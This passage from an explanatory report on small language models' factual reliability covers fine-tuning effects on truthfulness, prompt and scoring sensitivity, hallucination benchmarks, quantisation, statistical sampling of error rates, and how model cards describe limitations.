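Fine-tuning on accurate plot summaries made two of the three models less accurate, while fine-tuning on the models' own filtered text improved all three, even though that text contained more errors. The internal filter did better than the external one in every case, though by only 0.1 points for Llama 2 on plots.

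Much of the improvement comes from making fewer claims. Mistral's biographies shrank from 63 claims to about 10, and its refusals rose from 1% to 29%. A control that kept claims at random still reached 53.4%, achieving about half of the total gain. By a rough calculation, a typical biography went from 19 supported and 44 unsupported claims to 8 supported and 2 or 3 unsupported. This helps someone who will not check the answer, provided that a short answer is enough. The program MiniCheck both scored the final results and supplied the labels for the classifier, so the scores may favor the filtered versions.

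### Adapting very small models to medicine, law and finance

Paramkusham tested the kind of fine-tuning a small company might do, adapting TinyLlama 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma-2 2B to healthcare, law and finance with 9,502 to 15,000 examples per field in the basic version. The healthcare data combined questions from the US medical licensing exam with yes-or-no questions about research papers. Besides ordinary adapters, Paramkusham tried three ways of protecting safety: preference optimisation, mixing safety examples into the data, and merging in a separately trained safety adapter. Each set-up was run three times with clean data and three times with deliberately corrupted data, for a total of 216 runs.

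The study measured improvement on the task by how well the adapted model predicted the reference answers in held-out data from the same field. A model can improve on this measure by learning the wording and layout of the answers, so the gain doesn't show how many more medical questions it answers correctly.

Whether truthfulness fell depended on the model. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Gemma-2 lost 5.6 to 6.9 points after training on healthcare or finance, while Llama 3.2 gained about 2 points on law and finance. Paramkusham had expected a loss in every case. The changes may have been modest partly because the adapters changed only the attention layers, which took in almost no new facts in the experiment by Kaplan and colleagues.

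The study also sent each model 200 harmful requests. After ordinary adaptation, the share that the safety-trained models answered rose by 3.3 percentage points on average, and by 10.3 for Gemma-2 after healthcare training. None of the three protective methods helped. Mixing in safety examples raised the share by 9.6 points on average and by 45 in the worst case. Merging in the safety adapter made little difference to harmful answers but lowered Gemma-2's TruthfulQA score by another 4 points.

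### A learning rate that limits the damage

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, propose FINCH, a method that changes only the learning rate. They taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors and measured the side effects with TruthfulQA, HaluEval and a calibration test. In HaluEval, the model sees a true answer and a hallucinated one and must identify the hallucinated one. In the calibration test, the model gave a confidence from 0 to 100 with each TruthfulQA answer. The test uses the Brier score, which is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

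| Training | Accuracy on new facts | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | Brier score (× 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 83.5% | −13.9 | −9.8 | +14.7 |
| LoRA adapter | 82.3% | −16.4 | −4.3 | +14.9 |
| STM | 53.8% | −0.7 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | −2.6 | +3.3 | +9.1 |

The last three columns show changes from the original model. The test of new facts is multiple-choice, so the original model could score 53.5% without having learned about the authors. STM is an earlier method that ignores the words that are hardest for the model to predict. It avoids most of the damage, but the model learns almost nothing.

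FINCH starts from a limit on how much one training step can harm old knowledge. Each step moves the parameters by the learning rate η times the gradient, the direction that most quickly reduces the error on the current examples. For small steps, the probability of an old answer can therefore change by at most a constant times η times the gradient's length. That length is itself at most a constant times the square root of the loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts the current examples. Together, these give:

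forgetting per step ≤ constant × η × √L

Unfamiliar facts have a high loss, so with a fixed learning rate the limit is loosest when training on them begins. FINCH keeps the limit constant by setting the learning rate to η = κ / √L, where L is the loss and κ is a constant. Compared with the learning rate at a loss of 1, the rate is half as large at a loss of 4 and twice as large at 0.25. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the loss and caps the learning rate.

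The limit is only an upper bound, and Prashant and colleagues proved it for a simpler training algorithm than the one they used, so the experiments are the main evidence for the method. Across three tasks and two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, FINCH cut the total loss on general benchmarks by 93%. A small fixed learning rate also reduced forgetting, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%.

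With FINCH, calibration recovered much less than truthfulness. Accuracy fell by 13.9 points under standard training. If a model always claimed 90% confidence, that fall would raise its Brier score by about 11 points, which is most of the rise under standard training. With FINCH, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, which by the same calculation would raise the score by about 2 points, but the score rose by 9.1. Even when a fine-tuned model keeps its accuracy, its stated confidence may have become a worse guide to which answers are wrong.

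### Narrow training without measured loss

Fine-tuning can raise a model's factual accuracy as well as lower it. Kaplan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction data set, and tested it on facts outside that set. Accuracy fell from 82.0% to 79.5% with standard training, but rose to 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. These gains probably occurred because learning to answer questions makes stored facts easier to produce. On AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares each answer with a common reference answer, the judge preferred the base model's answers 38.8% of the time and the three trained versions' answers 47.2% to 52.3% of the time.

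*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* gives a narrower example. Training Mistral only on its own filtered biographies raised its share of supported claims about medical terms from 34.6% to 53.6%. With the internal filter, training on one subject and testing on another raised this share in 11 of 12 cases and lowered it by one point in the other. However, the answers usually became shorter, and the study did not test other abilities, so it is weaker evidence than the Alpaca test that fine-tuning caused no other losses.

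### A before-and-after test

The same training can harm one model and help another, so the practical approach is to test the model both before and after fine-tuning. In the steps below, "base model" means whichever model the fine-tuning started from.

1. Write about 1,000 short questions whose answers are not in the fine-tuning data. Include names that resemble those in the data, because the facts about them are the most likely to suffer, and some questions from unrelated fields.
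2. Sort the questions with the base model. Kaplan and colleagues asked each one 20 times, with three randomly chosen worked examples in each prompt. Questions the model always gets right are known, and those it never gets right are unknown. Keep the rest as a third group, since weakly held facts should be the easiest to lose.
3. Ask both models every question again, using the prompt planned for real use. Allow them to decline and ask for a confidence from 0 to 100. The base model needs this fresh run because its earlier answers decided the groups. Reusing them would give it 100% on known facts, and any random variation would look like damage from training.
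4. Count right, wrong and declined answers separately for each group, and read a sample of the refusals. Paramkusham found that a keyword search had missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe, which inflated one model's rate of harmful answers several times over.

The following figures are invented, with 500 known and 500 unknown questions.

| | Known, base | Known, tuned | Unknown, base | Unknown, tuned |
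|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 440 | 415 | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong | 40 | 80 | 190 | 400 |
| Declined | 20 | 5 | 300 | 75 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 83% | 2% | 5% |
| Abstention | 4% | 1% | 60% | 15% |
| Attempted accuracy | 92% | 84% | 5% | 6% |
| Average confidence when answering | 90% | 92% | 55% | 85% |

Overall accuracy barely changes, from 45% to 44%, but wrong answers more than double, from 230 to 480. Most of the increase comes from unknown questions that the base model declined. A simple calibration check compares average confidence with accuracy on attempted questions. On known facts, the tuned model's confidence is 8 points too high, whereas the base model's was slightly too low. On unknown facts, the base model's confidence was 50 points too high, and the tuned model's is 79 points too high.

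A five-point drop on known facts could be partly chance. If the tuned model missed 40 of 500 questions that the base model got right, and got 15 right that the base model missed, the standard error of the difference is about √(40 + 15) / 500, or 1.5 points. The true loss is then probably between 2 and 8 points. With the same rates on only 100 questions, the true loss could plausibly be zero.

If the tuned model does worse, a second training run without the unknown facts shows whether they caused the damage. If they did, and the model doesn't need to learn them, the simplest remedy is to leave them out or stop training earlier. If the model does need them, self-distillation or FINCH can reduce the harm. Becker and colleagues consider fine-tuning a poor way to add knowledge, and recommend retrieving the facts from documents or continuing the model's initial training on much more text.

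## Measuring the error rate in the conditions of use

A before-and-after test shows what training did to a model, but only on questions the tester wrote. Users ask about other things, in their own words, and often supply documents that haven't been cleaned up. Hacks/Hackers makes this point about newsrooms in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, since reporters work under time pressure and with messier material than the benchmark uses. Real use usually differs from a benchmark in at least six ways.

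| Condition | In most benchmarks | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | One fixed prompt | A different prompt, and whatever users type |
| Turns | One question | A conversation that may contain earlier mistakes |
| Documents | Clean and relevant | Long, badly scanned or partly off the subject |
| Rare facts | As many as the designers chose | As many as users ask about |
| New facts | Left out, so that answers stay fixed | Prices, rules and staff that changed last week |
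| Weights | Usually 16 bits per parameter | Often compressed to 4 bits |

### Rewording the prompt

In May 2026 Karmakar and Chatterjee published an audit of 15 open models with 1.0 to 7.6 billion parameters. The main results come from ten models trained to follow instructions. The audit used five tests: judging whether a film review is positive (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), sorting news stories by topic (AG News), answering school science questions with four choices (ARC-Challenge), and answering harder questions with ten choices (MMLU-Pro).

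Every model received the same 500 items from each test under five prompts. The first was a plain instruction, the second listed the permitted answers before the question, the third added three worked examples, and the fourth dropped the instruction and ended with "The answer is:". The fifth changed the output format, which on the two question-and-answer tests meant asking the model to think step by step. The table shows the spread, the gap in percentage points between a model's best and worst accuracy under the first four prompts.

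| Model | Parameters (billion) | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News | ARC-Challenge | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.0 | 20.2 | 11.0 | 41.4 | 9.8 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 1.0 | 29.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 | 17.6 | 14.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 1.7 | 39.8 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 3.1 | 2.8 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 5.4 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 27.0 | 11.0 | 53.6 | 9.8 | 6.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 37.4 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
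| Gemma 3 4B | 4.0 | 45.6 | 25.4 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 7.0 | 91.6 | 53.8 | 75.4 | 56.8 | 26.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.2 | 50.0 | 25.4 | 37.4 | 10.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 | 9.6 | 21.8 | 23.6 | 4.8 | 18.8 |

Gemma 3 4B averaged 70.5% on ARC-Challenge, but its scores varied by 37 points across prompts, so its worst prompt must have scored 61% or less and its best about 80% or more. A developer who saw only the best result would expect at most half as many errors as the worst prompt produces. No model had stable scores on every task. Qwen 2.5 3B's scores barely varied on film reviews but varied by 40 points on MNLI, a task close to what a verifier does when it decides whether a document supports an answer.

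Larger models were not reliably steadier. The rank correlation between size and spread ranged from −0.24 on AG News to +0.47 on MNLI. A positive value means that larger models varied more. None of the five correlations was statistically significant, but with only ten models the threshold for significance is about 0.65, so a moderate correlation in either direction could have been missed.

The DeepSeek row probably reflects the scoring more than the model. A spread of 91.6 points means that its worst accuracy on SST-2 was at most 8.4%, while guessing between the test's two possible answers would get about half right. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the scoring program probably failed to find the answer. Recalculating without this model gives correlations from about −0.4 to +0.4, so the finding about size still holds.

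Karmakar and Chatterjee varied the instructions around each question but not the question itself. A developer normally sets those instructions, and can avoid much of the resulting variation in accuracy by testing the exact prompt that will be deployed and then not changing it. The spread they measured doesn't show how much accuracy varies when users phrase the same question differently.

### How scoring can create or hide errors

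With the step-by-step prompt, the five models that Karmakar and Chatterjee studied most closely still mostly chose the right answer on ARC-Challenge, but their measured average accuracy fell from 79.6% to 14.2%. Every one of them scored below the 25% expected from guessing. The scoring program looked for a letter at the start of the reply or alone on a line, and instead found words such as "Looking" or "First".

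Two repairs of the same replies confirmed this. Searching the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is" brought average accuracy back to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and having the model supply one letter brought it to 80.8%. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the two repairs gave results almost 19 points apart (71.0% and 89.6%), because some of its replies repeated letters until they hit the length limit and the text search picked up the wrong letter.

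A person reading those replies would have understood them, but a program that extracts the letter and passes it to a booking system or a patient record would have passed on the wrong one. The error rate that matters is therefore that of the whole system, measured after the parser has extracted the answer from the model's text.

Calibration depends on a similar choice. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which sorts answers into groups by confidence (ten in the audit) and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. With n_b of the n answers in group b:

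error = sum over groups of (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

There are two common ways to calculate a model's confidence in its answer. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 30% to the letter B, 10% to the other permitted letters combined, and 60% to words such as "The". The first formula uses the raw probability of B, which is 30%. The second divides that by the total probability of the permitted letters, which gives 0.30/0.40, or 75%. If 75% of such answers are right, the model looks badly calibrated by the first formula and perfectly calibrated by the second.

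Across 125 combinations of model, test and prompt, switching the formula used to compute confidence changed the calibration error by an average of 0.149 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Mistral 7B with one prompt on SST-2, the error fell from 0.891 to 0.066, even though the model's answers were identical. A confidence threshold for releasing answers therefore needs to be set with the same formula the live system will use.

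Asking the models how confident they were gave worse results than using their word probabilities. On MMLU-Pro, where the five main models got only 16% to 29% right, their stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than their accuracy. Llama 3.2 3B had a calibration error of 0.085 when Karmakar and Chatterjee used its word probabilities and 0.625 when they used its stated confidence. The prompt may explain part of this overconfidence, because it gave 0.8 as an example reply. A second version asked for a percentage and gave 75% as the example, so its similar results don't rule out this explanation. On the four easier tests, stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than word probabilities.

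With the plain prompt on SST-2, the parser could extract a stated confidence from only 0.2% of Mistral 7B's replies. A live system that sends low-confidence answers to a person also needs a rule for answers with no readable confidence.

### Conversations and rare facts

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in three-turn conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, and a second language model, playing the user, writes two follow-up questions. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues scored each model on about 500 conversations, 200 about programming and 100 about each of the other subjects.

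The prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims. For the three text subjects, a judge model takes up to five claims from each answer, searches for the cited source and reads it in full where possible. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. In programming, the whole reply counts as a hallucination if it contains an invented package, import or function. The average therefore combines the share of claims that are hallucinated in the text subjects with the share of replies that are hallucinated in programming.

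| Model | Average | Programming | Legal | Medical | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 71.0% | 77.3% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | 54.7% | 63.5% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 50.3% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 32.2% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 38.2% | 15.8% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 25.7% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% |
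| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 29.0% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% |

A true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination in these figures, so they are not the share of false statements. In the legal set, a wrong year in the citation is enough for a claim to count. Without web search, a model has to recall both the fact and where it was published, which is more than most applications require. The models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

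No model in the test is known to have between 1 and 10 billion parameters. The open models, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7, have hundreds of billions or more, and their average error rates were between 75.8% and 80.1%. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-5-nano, so its 85.1% error rate can't be used as an estimate for a 4-billion-parameter model. The trend within the GPT-5 family suggests that smaller models do worse, mainly on legal questions and programming. On medical guidelines, GPT-5-nano was only 2.5 points worse than GPT-5, because both failed almost every time.

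Web search eliminated most invented sources. On research questions, it reduced the share of Claude Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share not supported by the cited source from 83.9% to 29.5%. Search made little difference to GPT-5.2's legal answers and slightly worsened Claude's code. A small model with a search tool would also have to report its findings accurately.

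In the three text subjects, hallucinations became more frequent from one turn to the next. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, but they found that only 4% to 20% of the wrong references in the first answer to a research question came up again later. The follow-up questions may simply have been harder, since the simulated user tended to ask for more detail, and the study's design doesn't separate the two explanations. In programming, the rate fell over the conversation, apparently because the requests became narrower. A single-question test can therefore underestimate or overestimate a chat assistant's hallucination rate.

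A separate test of 350 short questions compared obscure facts with invented ones. Models often declined to answer when the painting or paper in question didn't exist. They were more likely to make something up about a real work from a local gallery or a real paper with fewer than 50 citations. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains traces of the real item, enough to prompt a guess. A small model stores fewer facts, so more of its users' questions are probably about things it has only partly learned. Testing it on imaginary products is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on real but little-known ones.

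### Long documents, new facts and compressed weights

Long inputs are a problem even for large models. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* uses 204 questions that ask for a figure the document doesn't contain, with text placed at the beginning, middle and end of the model's input. In the August 2026 results, GPT-5.5 passed 98.1% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81.4%, so one large model failed about ten times as often as another. *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* found that longer and noisier inputs hurt small models disproportionately, so a small model's score on short documents doesn't show how well it handles a 60-page contract. A direct check is to ask the model for things that are missing from real documents of the usual length.

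Benchmark designers tend to avoid facts that change. OpenAI chose SimpleQA questions whose answers should stay the same, and Fan and colleagues used only medical guidelines published before 2023, so that the models could have seen them in training. Neither test covers recent changes, such as a new tax threshold. A model without access to current documents will keep giving the old figure, so its error rate on such questions can rise from month to month even though the model has not changed.

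Compression, or quantisation, stores each parameter in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the software rounds each parameter to one of 16 levels, usually with a separate scale for each small group of parameters. This allows a 4-billion-parameter model to fit on a phone, but the phone isn't running quite the same model that the developer tested. Karmakar and Chatterjee, for instance, ran every model in a 16-bit format.

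4-bit compression could cause a model to lose many facts, since Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that it reduces storage capacity by about two thirds. However, an ordinary model stores much less than its limit, so it may lose less, and it would probably lose rarely seen facts first. Pandey's poor results with retrieved passages came from 4-bit models, but without a 16-bit comparison, we can't tell how much of the problem compression caused.

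Measuring the effect of compression on a particular model takes little effort, because both versions can answer the same questions, as in the before-and-after test of fine-tuning. If compression turns 25 right answers wrong and 15 wrong answers right in a test of 1,000 questions, accuracy falls by 1 percentage point, and the true effect probably lies between a gain of 0.2 points and a loss of 2.2.

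### Error rates from live use

The evidence above doesn't show how often people found a small model's answers wrong in actual use at a clinic, law firm, help desk or public office, which is what a user would most like to know. Humains.com says its customer-service systems have stayed accurate since 2023 but gives no error rate. Karmakar and Chatterjee say they did not test interactive deployment, and HalluHard uses a language model as the user.

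The reliability of a supplier's own error rate depends on how the supplier chose the answers, who judged them, and whether the judges had the correct information to check them against. A rate based on complaints is almost certainly too low, because users can't report errors they don't notice. If users notice and report one wrong answer in ten, 20 complaints in 10,000 answers mean about 200 wrong answers. Even a carefully measured rate from another organisation applies only if its prompt, documents and users are similar to those in the intended use.

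### Drawing and labelling a sample

Using real queries is the surest way to make the test match the wording, conversations, documents and rare facts found in actual use. Before launch, these queries can come from a trial in which the model answers but staff don't yet rely on its answers.

1. Draw answers at random from the trial, with the final prompt, documents, compression and parser in place. If the system has a verifier, draw from the answers that pass it. Count declined questions separately.
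2. Have two people label each answer as right or wrong, independently and with the evidence at hand. They should not know which model wrote the answer, how confident it was or what the verifier decided. A third person settles disagreements.
3. Sort the errors by the harm they could do, using categories fixed before anyone sees the answers.
4. Calculate a range for the true rate, overall and for the serious errors alone.

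A judge model can't replace human checkers when errors are rare. HalluHard's judge disagreed with human labels on whether a source supported a claim about 12% of the time. That is tolerable when the models being tested fail on half their claims, but too much to measure an error rate of 2%. The two graduate students who checked the judge also disagreed with each other on 7.5% of these decisions. They needed about 10 hours for just over 120 claims because they had to read the papers first.

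Small labelling mistakes can distort the measured error rate. Suppose the true error rate is 2%, and the labellers miss a fifth of the errors and wrongly reject 1% of the right answers. They will report an error rate of 0.8 × 2% + 0.01 × 98%, or about 2.6%, and more than a third of the answers they mark wrong will be right.

A purely random sample may contain very few of the questions that matter most. If 5% of queries concern medication, a sample of 400 contains about 20 of them, and finding no errors in 20 is still compatible with a rate of 16%. It is better to draw, say, 200 medication answers and 200 others. If 10 of the first group and 3 of the second are wrong, the overall rate isn't 13 in 400, because the sample contains far too many medication questions. Weighting each group by its real share gives:

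0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 1.5% ≈ 1.7%

The medication rate of 5% should be reported beside this figure, since the average conceals it.

If an assistant runs entirely on users' phones, evaluators may have no queries to sample. Volunteers can share theirs, but they will probably leave out some embarrassing medical or financial questions.

### From a count of errors to a range

Eight wrong answers in a sample of 400 give an error rate of 2%. Another 400 answers from the same system might contain 5 wrong ones or 12. The Wilson interval gives a range of true rates that fit the count. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of answers and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

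[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 8 errors in 400:

(0.0248 ± 0.0145) / 1.0096 = 1.0% to 3.9%

That means roughly 100 to 390 wrong answers in 10,000. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly for rare errors. If the sample contains no errors, it gives a range from 0 to 0, which would mean the model is never wrong.

| Errors found | Answers checked | 95% range for the true rate | Wrong answers in 10,000 |
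|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.6% to 7.0% | 55 to 700 |
| 8 | 400 | 1.0% to 3.9% | 100 to 390 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.3% to 3.1% | 130 to 310 |
| 1 | 400 | 0.04% to 1.4% | 4 to 140 |
| 0 | 300 | 0% to 1.3% | 0 to 130 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 to 40 |

The fourth row shows the case where only one of the eight errors is serious. A team in that position couldn't tell whether to expect 4 or 140 serious errors in 10,000 answers.

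If a sample of n answers contains no errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/n. This comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no errors when the true rate is p, to 5%. A sample of 300 answers without an error is therefore still consistent with a rate of about 1%. (The Wilson range is slightly wider because it leaves 2.5% rather than 5% above its upper end.) Showing that a rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 answers without an error. At five minutes an answer, that is 250 hours of checking for each labeller, so for some high-stakes uses it will be impractical to collect enough evidence to justify unchecked use.

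The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but answers from the same conversation, or about the same badly scanned document, tend to be wrong together. With m answers per conversation and a correlation of r between their errors, n answers carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent ones. At three answers per conversation and r = 0.3, 400 answers are equivalent to about 250 independent ones, and the range around 2% widens to between 0.9% and 4.6%. Drawing one answer from each conversation avoids the problem.

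### When to measure again

A measured error rate applies only to one combination of model, prompt, documents and users. It needs to be measured again when any of these changes, even in ways that look minor, such as a new compression setting or a rewritten instruction. Changes can also go unnoticed, as when a hosting company updates a model or a help page goes out of date, so it is worth checking a small sample every month or quarter.

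Two separate samples of 400 answers are too small to detect most changes. If the first contains 8 errors and the second 16, the measured error rate rises by 2 points, but the 95% range for the difference runs from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of 4.4. When only the model, prompt or compression has changed, running the old queries through the new version gives a more precise comparison. If the new version gets 12 answers wrong that used to be right and corrects 4 old errors, the rise is again 2 points, but its range is about 0 to 4. This method also reduces labelling, because labellers need to check only the answers whose content has changed.

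Old queries can't show what a new group of users will ask. If a hospital extends a tool from its pharmacists to its patients, the questions will be vaguer and the readers less able to spot a mistake, so the hospital needs a new sample for both the error rate and the harm categories. A new document set also requires a new sample, because the old queries didn't test its gaps and contradictions.

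## Reading what the model card says about limits

Before spending weeks labelling answers, a team would do well to check what the developer has published about the model's failures. This information is usually in the model card, which describes what the model is for, how the developer trained and tested it, and where it is likely to go wrong. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019. On Hugging Face, the card appears as the model's front page. The site's template has a section for bias, risks and limitations, but developers can leave it empty.

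The card is separate from the licence, which sets out what people may legally do with the model, and from the acceptable-use policy, which lists uses the developer forbids. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), for example, refers readers to the Apache 2.0 licence and to a separate usage policy. In the card for Phi-4-mini, Microsoft states that nothing in the card restricts or changes the licence, so a company would not breach the licence by ignoring the card's advice about health questions. Users of MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma 3, must accept terms of use on Google's *medgemma-4b-it* page before downloading it. Google's developer page allows any use that complies with those terms.

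### What the cards contain

The table below covers six models. Phi-4-mini has 3.8 billion parameters and MedGemma has 4 billion. Google DeepMind's card for Gemma 4 (2026) describes five sizes, from 2.3 to 30.7 billion parameters. ServiceNow, a business software company, has published cards for two models it fine-tuned for its own platform. The first, released in November 2024, is based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the second, released in May 2025, on a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model. gpt-oss-20b has 21 billion parameters, more than any other model here except the largest Gemma 4 versions. It has two rows because OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* page on Hugging Face differs a good deal from the full card.

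| Card | Factual error rate | Tasks to avoid | Human review | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, full card | 91.4% wrong on SimpleQA, 53.2% on PersonQA | Diagnosing or treating disease | Not requested in the parts on facts and health | "do not replace a medical professional" |
| gpt-oss-20b, Hugging Face page | None | None | Not requested | "increased trust in outputs" |
| Phi-4-mini | None, though it gives a TruthfulQA score | None ruled out, but legal and health advice need extra assessment | For some code only | "does not have the capacity to store too much factual knowledge" |
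| Gemma 4 | None | None in the list of limitations | Not requested in that list | "they are not knowledge bases" |
| MedGemma 4B | Follows from its test scores, such as 35.6% wrong on MedQA | Directly informing diagnosis, treatment or patient management | Independent verification of all outputs | "should be considered preliminary and require independent verification" |
| ServiceNow, 8 billion | None (names metrics without values) | None, but accuracy outside English is not guaranteed | For every suggestion | "require human review before implementation" |
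| ServiceNow, 12 billion | None (hallucination assessed, no result given) | Fully autonomous decisions | In business-critical workflows | "does not support fully autonomous decision-making" |

Only the full gpt-oss-20b card gives a closed-book error rate, which makes the model look like the worst of the six. This is probably unfair, since the model answered more SimpleQA questions correctly than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 did. The results table in the Gemma 4 card includes neither SimpleQA nor FACTS Grounding, so a reader comparing the two cards sees an error rate only for gpt-oss-20b. Anyone who rejects a model because of its published error rate should first check that the alternative has one.

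The two gpt-oss-20b documents also give different impressions of the model's written reasoning. On the Hugging Face page, OpenAI presents access to the reasoning as a way to debug the model and trust its outputs more, though it adds that end users shouldn't see it. In the full card, OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content. The Hugging Face page links to the full card but has no limitations section of its own. It recorded 7.4 million downloads in one month, and many of those users have probably never opened the full card.

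Copies of a model card can introduce mistakes. In NVIDIA's copy of the Phi-4-mini card, the older Phi-3.5-mini scores 77.7% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions on which the much stronger GPT-4o-mini scores 41.1%. Phi-3.5-mini's scores seem to have shifted down by one row. As printed, the TruthfulQA score falls from 75.1% for Phi-3.5-mini to 66.4% for Phi-4-mini. If the scores did shift, Phi-3.5-mini's real score is the 65.6% in the row below, and Phi-4-mini is slightly better.

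### Measured limits

The statements about limits in these cards are measured limits, general warnings or conditions of use. A measured limit is a test result showing how often the model fails at a task. It is the most useful kind because a reader can use it to estimate how many errors to expect, if the test resembles the intended use.

PersonQA, which OpenAI uses alongside SimpleQA, contains questions about people. The full card describes it as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, and gives gpt-oss-20b an accuracy of 15.5% and a hallucination rate of 53.2%. Both figures must be shares of all the questions, because they add up to 68.7%, and shares of attempted answers would add up to 100%. The model declined the other 31%, and 77% of the answers it gave (53.2/68.7) were wrong.

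In 1,000 similar questions, a user could expect about 155 right answers and 532 wrong ones. This error rate is enough to rule out unchecked use for closed-book questions about people. OpenAI evaluated the model in the same compressed format it distributes, so the figures apply to the version people run. The model had no web access in these tests, so the figures don't show how it would perform with a search tool.

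Some measured limits appear in a card's results table without comment. Google DeepMind's card for Gemma 4 lists inputs of up to 128,000 tokens among the smaller models' capabilities. It also reports results on MRCR, a test in which the model picks out one of several similar items from a very long text. With eight items and 128,000 tokens, the E4B version (4.5 billion parameters, or 8 billion with its embedding tables) scored 25.4%, and the largest version scored 66.4%. Someone who plans to give the small model whole case files has good reason to split them up first, or at least to test it on files of that length.

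A favourable summary can also hide a poor result. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b does slightly better than its older and larger o1 model on HealthBench, a test based on realistic health conversations (42.5% against 41.8%). On HealthBench Consensus, the part that several physicians validated, gpt-oss-20b scored 82.6%, the lowest of the seven models OpenAI compared. GPT-4o scored 88.7%, despite doing much worse than gpt-oss-20b on the full test. More reasoning didn't help, as gpt-oss-20b scored 84.9% at its lowest reasoning setting.

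### General warnings

The second kind of statement is a warning that the model can be wrong, with no detail about how often or when. Google DeepMind warns that Gemma 4 models may produce incorrect or outdated facts. It uses the same words for all five sizes, although the larger ones almost certainly store far more facts, so the warning can't help a reader choose between the 2-billion-parameter and 31-billion-parameter versions. ServiceNow gives an equally general warning that its 8-billion-parameter model, like all language models, can produce inaccurate outputs.

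Microsoft's warning about Phi-4-mini is more useful because it gives a cause and a possible remedy. The model is too small to store much factual knowledge, and connecting it to a search engine may help. According to the card, Microsoft also made the problem worse by removing facts, such as the result of a particular Premier League match, from the training data to leave more of the model's capacity for reasoning. A developer building a sports assistant can tell from this that the model will need a source of match results, because more careful prompting won't recover the missing facts.

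Supplying documents doesn't always help, since Pandey found that small models often failed to use a passage that contained the answer. Microsoft's testers found that Phi-4-mini sometimes invents function names or web addresses when it has tools to call. The model card's warning is a reason to test the model with documents, but it doesn't show that the model works well with them.

### Conditions of use

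A condition of use states what a person must or must not do when using the model. The clearest example is ServiceNow's requirement that people review the 8-billion-parameter model's suggestions. Google says it doesn't intend MedGemma's outputs to directly inform diagnosis or treatment, and that all of them need verification and "clinical correlation", meaning comparison with a patient's other findings. Google DeepMind's current MedGemma page has the same wording.

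Conditions like these show that the developer did not design or test the model for unchecked use, but they give very little information about its accuracy. ServiceNow could attach the same sentence to a model that is wrong once in 1,000 answers and to one that is wrong once in three. ServiceNow leaves the review to the people using the model, and none of the cards states how thorough a review must be or how many errors it should catch.

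The wording can also leave doubt about which uses it covers. For the 12-billion-parameter model, ServiceNow requires human validation in "business-critical workflows" but does not define the term. Members of a support team could reasonably disagree about whether it includes an automatic reply on holiday allowances. The card for the 8-billion-parameter model requires review of its text suggestions, but ServiceNow also uses that model in a filter that detects offensive messages and attempts to manipulate its AI tools. Nobody could review every decision at the speed ServiceNow designed the filter to run. ServiceNow probably wrote the condition with drafted text in mind.

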